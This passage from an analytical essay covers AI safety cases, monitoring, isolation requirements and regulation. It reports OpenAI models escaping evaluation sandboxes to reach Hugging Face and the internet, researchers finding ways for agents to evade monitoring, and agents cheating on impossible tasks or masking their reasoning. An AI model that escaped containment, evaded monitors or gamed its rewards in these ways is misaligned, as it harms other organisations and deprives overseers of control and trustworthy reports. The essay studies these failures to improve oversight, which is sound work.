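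Feakins and colleagues reply that in a proper safety case, developers collect evidence about risk from the start of development, when it can still change the design, and throughout the system's life. They accept that much work on safety cases for advanced AI falls short because it mainly justifies releasing a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks at every stage, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

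Starting a safety case early doesn't remove its author's bias, so somebody else should look for flaws. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving this job to outside "safety-case red-teamers." Another proposal is to review an opposing "risk case" as well, though Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

A review by METR (2026) found weaknesses in the evidence for a safety conclusion that METR itself accepted. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence for this and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, and agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.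 A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was true would have missed these faults, and the same weak method could have supported a false conclusion about the next model.

The company still controls much of this scrutiny. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. METR's reviewers had far more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so readers of the public version have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

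Anthropic asked one of its own models to review the August report's misalignment section. According to The Next Web, the 24-minute review described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. An outside reviewer would be in a stronger position if a rule gave them access to the evidence and let them publish their conclusions without the company's permission.

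### When evidence expires

Even a sound safety case applies only to the system tested, so its evidence expires when the model, instructions, tools or users change. Anthropic's 2025 pilot dealt with this by defining which later models it covered. It included Claude Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

If the cluster got a new model every three months, each version would run for only about 90 nights. By the earlier rule, 90 nights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one night in 30. The operators can't reach 10,950 nights with any single version, so they have to rely on retesting.

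Change control keeps the retesting manageable. The operators record the exact version of the model, instructions, tools and permissions. Before changing any of them, they work out which sub-claims depend on it, repeat the relevant tests and keep the old version in case they need to go back. A safety case helps because it links each piece of evidence to a particular sub-claim:

| Change | What it puts in doubt | Retest |
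|---|---|---|
| New model | How often the agent attempts harm, and whether reviewers recognise its harmful commands | Replay recorded nights and stage harmful actions |
| Reworded instructions | How often the agent attempts harm | Replay recorded nights |
| New tool | Whether the boundary and the list of harms are complete | Repeat the hazard analysis and add the tool to the nightly script |
| Storage update | The storage rule and recovery | Run the script and a trial restore |
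| New team on the cluster | Who owns which files, and how much damage the agent could do | Update the boundary and test the new team's folders |

An agent can also change itself, for example by saving notes that affect its later work. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each lasting update an AI system makes to itself as a new version, with independent tests and a person's confirmation for consequential changes. Doing this for routine notes could take more time than the agent saves, so the operators might delete the notes each morning instead.

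### Incidents and monitoring

Operators also need evidence from use, because retesting covers only the changes they know about. Engineers in other fields use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Staff report each failure, find and fix its cause, then check whether the failure rate has fallen.

That last check requires exposure as well as a count. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019:

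| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate. Its apparent improvement and Zoox's slight increase could both be due to chance, but Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. These events are only a rough guide to safety, because a car can behave dangerously without anybody taking over. Public incident reports about AI agents have no equivalent of miles driven, so they can help explain causes but can't be used to estimate rates.

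Serious events on the cluster would be too rare to show whether a fix had worked, but blocked attempts are more common and can provide some evidence. Suppose the operators clarify the agent's instructions, and harmful attempts fall from 20 in 100 nights to 10 in the next 100. If the change had no effect, a split at least this favourable would occur about 5% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

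Monitoring can also trigger a retest when nobody has knowingly changed anything. The safety case allows about six harmful attempts in 30 nights. The operators could pause the agent and retest if they saw 12 or more in a month. At the assumed rate, chance alone would produce a count that high in about 2% of months, or once every four years. They should also watch for gradual changes in tool errors, refusals and human overrides, which may reveal a problem before harmful attempts increase.

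Monitoring fails if a fault also turns off the records. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms contractors used to rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging.

Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic concluded that similar gaps were more likely than it had thought, and it raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered these platforms, so even perfect evidence about the filters elsewhere would not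 have closed the gap. The cluster's operators could guard against a similar fault by sending a harmless test command through every route to the agent's tools and checking that it appears in the log each time.

One company's incident report can also be evidence about another company's systems. The Office of Rep. Casar, in the US House of Representatives, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing its test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident known at the time had gone unnoticed for about three months. Developers would learn more from one another if they reported near misses as well as harm, and how much each system was used.

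### Mathematically guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes replacing much of this judgement with a mathematical guarantee. It requires three components:

- A **world model** describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

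On the cluster, the specification might be that every dataset always has at least one complete copy. The world model would describe the disks, the permissions and the effect of each command. Unlike a record of thousands of nights without an incident, a proof could then cover every sequence of permitted commands, including ones no tester had tried and ones a malicious agent might choose.

The main objection is that the world model may be wrong. Suppose it treats every folder as separate, but a folder in the agent's project is really a link to another team's data. The agent could then delete that team's only copy even though the proof was valid. Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by asking for a cautious model that overestimates the possible effects where feasible. For instance, the model could treat any unfamiliar link as one that might lead to another team's files. But the more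 effects the model allows for, the more useful actions the verifier has to forbid.

A world model only has to describe what the specification depends on. This makes the proposal much more practical for a claim about stored files than for one such as "the agent will not help anyone cause a catastrophe", which would require a model of how people might use the agent's answers. The meaning of "help" would also be hard to specify. Faster proof search would not solve either problem.

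*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". It also describes work on building systems from smaller verified parts, and on turning some of what a model has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. The second approach has limits because people can't spell out how they do some things, such as recognising a face. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose neural networks, because people have long questioned whether these methods are practical even for simpler software.

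Proofs about the software around a model are more feasible, as Sankar and colleagues showed with their rule-based check on tool calls. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a similar attempt to get guarantees that don't depend on the model being aligned. The cluster's operators could use such a proof as evidence that the storage rule works as written, but they would still need tests and incident reports to learn whether the rule covers the harm the agent actually attempts.

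## Requirements for training runs, evaluations and agents inside AI companies

The cluster's operators can retest their agent each time they get a new model. An AI company can't easily do this with a model it is still training, because every round of training changes the model and makes earlier evidence about it less reliable. Training runs, evaluations and internal agents therefore need requirements that work before anyone knows how the model behaves.

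### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and reached another company's systems. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a safety rule that applied only to released products would not have covered it.

OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some safeguards for the evaluation to measure the models' full ability, according to its technical report on the incident. If a model refuses a hacking exercise, the developer learns little about how well it can hack, which the developer needs to know in case somebody gets past the refusals. But the safeguards also restrain the model itself. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during such an exercise. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

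The cluster's operators have a target of one serious event in 3,650 nights, and review by the engineer and the automated reviewer reduces the rate of such events 9.6-fold. Without that review, a serious event would occur about once every 380 nights. At that rate, a company running 1,000 copies of the agent at once, as it might in a large evaluation, could expect between two and three serious events every night. This estimate assumes that the new model attempts harm as rarely as the old one, which is one of the things an evaluation is supposed to test.

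OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research from internal deployment, the use of a model by a company's own staff. Research models stay in sandboxes, while models in internal deployment go through alignment tests and close monitoring. Staff can still run into behaviour that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. It then wrote new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. A small internal trial is a good way to find such failures, as long as the model can't reach anything whose loss would be serious.

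### No single failure may open a way out

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the isolation requirement that followed the July incident. Compromising one workload or supporting service must not be enough to give an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks. This is similar to aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

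Engineers can test this requirement by deliberately opening one layer at a time and checking whether a harmless program gets out. OpenAI's new design has separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider cluster, and prevents a workload from changing its own limits. OpenAI is also removing or isolating shared services, which could otherwise undermine both layers.

Even separate layers may not fail independently against a capable agent. After finding one flaw, the agent can keep looking for another, and the skill that got it through the first layer will probably help with the second. The rule is still worthwhile because it gives monitors more time to notice the agent looking for flaws.

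OpenAI wrote the requirement but did not meet it everywhere. About a month after the announcement, the agent in the September incident reached the internet from a training sandbox. OpenAI had described some of its controls in August as work in progress, so the September failure is stronger evidence about how slowly a company can implement such a rule than about the rule itself.

### Monitoring research as well as products

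Before July, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on internal coding agents and on many of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. It did not cover the evaluations involved in the incident. In August, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. On 7 August, it decided that Astra, a more capable model then in development, might have critical hacking abilities. Staff then had to monitor all of Astra's work with tools.

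OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. This is a lot for a company short of processors, but probably less than it would lose if an incident stopped its research for weeks. The company also says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but a new kind of misbehaviour could be harder to catch. The estimate comes from replaying a known incident, after OpenAI had used its investigation to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

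METR reported in October that two outside researchers, one from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's earlier system for monitoring its internal agents, as it stood on 21 July. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring.

As of its October account, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to evade detection. The audits are especially important because tests on past incidents can't show what the monitors are missing now.

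If training penalises a model whenever its written reasoning looks suspicious, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and still misbehave. Developers can reduce this risk by grading the model's actions and using alerts about its reasoning mainly to stop runs and repair faulty tasks. But because they also want training to discourage bad behaviour, they are constantly tempted to train on everything the monitors find.

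OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. This would let security keep pace with faster agents. It would also create a risk of common-cause failure, because a monitor built on the same model as the agent may overlook the same things.

### Who can stop a run and who can restart it

OpenAI had several chances to act before July. In late May, a team saw agents with internet access but did not escalate the problem. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation. According to the OpenAI technical report, the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. The company interrupted its evaluations after another alert on 5 July but resumed them on 7 July. It began stopping them again on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs.

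According to the report, part of the problem is how companies classify incidents. When an agent gets around a restriction, one team may see a security fault and another a training problem, and both may miss how serious it is. OpenAI's new protocol therefore ties escalation to what the agent does. Triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and breaches of another company's security. Under such a rule, the team that noticed the internet access in May would not have needed to understand its significance before reporting it.

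The protocol must also specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Restarting requires as much care as stopping, since agents were back on the internet the day after the evaluations resumed. A researcher who needs the results shouldn't be the only person approving a restart. Someone who understands the cause of the first incident should also have to agree, and be able to refuse until there is a fix.

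Authority to stop a model is of little use if stopping it takes hours. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that connects every research workload in which a model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At one action every 14 seconds, the cluster agent would take two or three more actions in that time, compared with about 625 during the delay in September. However, the decision itself could take 30 minutes under the rule for severe alerts. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

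Control Room stops model output if it goes down. This is the right default for dangerous research, because an agent can't escape control by disabling the system that can shut it off. But an ordinary software fault could halt research across the company. If that happened often, staff would want a way around the system, and any bypass they built would weaken it.

### Rewarding an agent for stopping

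The July models rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The evaluation contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a previously solved one. Impossibility may not explain the whole difference, because hard tasks also keep agents working longer, which gives them more opportunities to do something unwanted.

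OpenAI is expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Without such rewards, training can favour cheating. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0. On an impossible task, an honest agent scores 0, but an agent that cheats scores half a point on average if graders catch half of the cheats.

Now suppose that an honest stop earns 0.2 points and a detected cheat loses 1 point. If graders catch half of cheats, cheating earns an average of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so stopping is better. If they catch only 30%, cheating earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so cheating is better. With these rewards, stopping is better only if graders catch more than 40% of cheats.

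Making the reward much larger would encourage agents to quit too early. If an honest stop earned 0.6 points, an agent would score better by giving up on any task it had less than a 60% chance of solving. Developers therefore need to mix solvable and impossible tasks, and measure both how often the agent cheats and how often it quits too early. Removing tasks that are impossible by mistake would also help. OpenAI's report describes a training task in May that unintentionally depended on files the agent could not reach.

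The same principle would apply to an experiment on the cluster whose dataset is missing. The agent should get credit for reporting the missing data, but not for finding a substitute in another team's storage.

### The pause in training

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, and that run was still on hold on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents.

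Smaller runs are cheaper and less dangerous, but they provide incomplete evidence about a larger one, because a model may gain the ability to get past a control only after more training. It is sensible for developers to increase the scale in steps and set the conditions for each step beforehand, so that they don't decide what counts as enough evidence while under pressure to finish.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Forlini argued that if OpenAI had been fully unaware of what its agents were doing, its ability to monitor them was in doubt. OpenAI later admitted that some staff had seen warning signs, which shifts part of the criticism from detection to escalation.

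In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing unexpected or concerning model behaviour. It came with six reports on such behaviour from the previous six months. Reports like these help other developers look for the same faults, but OpenAI still chooses which ones to publish.

### What would make a company pause

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy for catastrophic risks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The comparison here uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

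| | What triggers stricter safeguards | Who decides | What would pause work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds and the company's own risk reports | Company leaders, with outside review of some reports | No automatic trigger since February 2026 |
| OpenAI | A model reaching "High" or "Critical" capability | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Critical capability without adequate safeguards, or a severe alert that staff cannot rule out |
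| Google DeepMind | A model reaching a "critical capability level" | The company's governance bodies | Lack of an adequate safety case, which can hold up a release |

All three companies make the final decision themselves. For research, they differ mainly in how early the safeguards apply. OpenAI's framework requires them during development once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach it. At this level in cybersecurity, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Work on Astra continued for workloads that met the new security requirements, while many others waited.

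Google DeepMind's policy focuses more on release. Its 2025 version extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment, but only for models with advanced abilities in AI research. A company that applied the same rule to hacking would review a model with advanced hacking abilities before giving thousands of internal agents access to it.

Anthropic said in a November securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models. Under the current policy, reaching a threshold does not automatically stop training.

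### The pledge Anthropic dropped

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

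The company mainly argued that a pledge by one developer doesn't stop the others. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. If a careful developer stopped and a careless one took the lead, the overall risk could rise. A fixed trigger can also be set at the wrong point, because a company has to choose it years before it understands the model that will trigger it.

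Critics reply that a commitment to pause is useful because it binds a company when pausing is expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. In November, The Next Web reported on a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision.

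Both sides have a point, but the critics have the stronger argument about trust. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that changes this fast, but it also means outsiders can't rely on a promise that the company may remove before it has any effect.

OpenAI slowed its most advanced training on its own, at what it called great cost, and then returned to developing leading models. A company can therefore pause briefly in response to a specific danger without an agreement among rivals. This is little evidence that a company could pause for a year or more, since it could lose its competitive position. Semafor reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement. Companies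 might find it easier to keep a narrower pledge under competition, such as a promise to stop any run after an unexplained escape and to publish the conditions for restarting it.

### State laws and internal use

Some of these voluntary policies now have legal force. GovAI notes that company frameworks provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These laws generally let companies choose their own thresholds, but require companies to publish them and hold them accountable for what they publish.

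California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's published framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

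Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such deception. The July incident injured nobody and began in a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the law required a report. A clearer rule would cover any case in which an agent leaves its test environment and reaches someone else's systems.

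New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers, says it will apply to large developers of advanced AI with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. For research incidents, a shorter deadline helps mainly if staff escalate problems quickly. In OpenAI's case, nearly eight weeks passed between the first signs and the investigation that uncovered the wider problem. With a delay like that, a company could meet a 72-hour deadline counted from its leaders' discovery and still report weeks too late.

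Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds an outside check. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An audit could show whether a company's monitors cover the training runs it promised to monitor in its framework. The audit would be less useful if the framework contained little about research, because the auditor would have few commitments to check in that area.

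### The EU's research exemption

The EU's position on internal research is less clear. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would not usually cover an agent in a training run. The rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which could cause harm on a large scale, are more relevant. Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce risks that may come from development as well as release or use. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers. According to The Next Web, the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

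Article 2, however, excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. The exemption is understandable, since a university or start-up should be able to experiment without meeting every requirement for a finished product. Applied literally, it could also leave a company's most dangerous models outside the Act if the company withholds them from release because of the danger.

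The strongest counterargument is that testing a model already on the EU market is hard to describe as research before release. OpenAI's July incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month, as well as the unreleased prototype. Sol's exact release date would matter, as would the part each model played. The prototype drove most of the activity, which helps OpenAI's argument.

Another counterargument is that Article 2 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that reaches another company's systems is acting in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as gathering data on a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI meant its evaluation to stay in a sandbox. An accidental escape therefore fits the ordinary meaning of "testing in real-world conditions" better than it fits the Act's definition.

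By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. If it proceeds, it will probably have to show either that the tests fall under the Act because of the released models, or that a provider's duty to manage risks from development also covers its unreleased models. The second reading would do more for safety, because it would also cover a prototype that never leaves the company except by accident.
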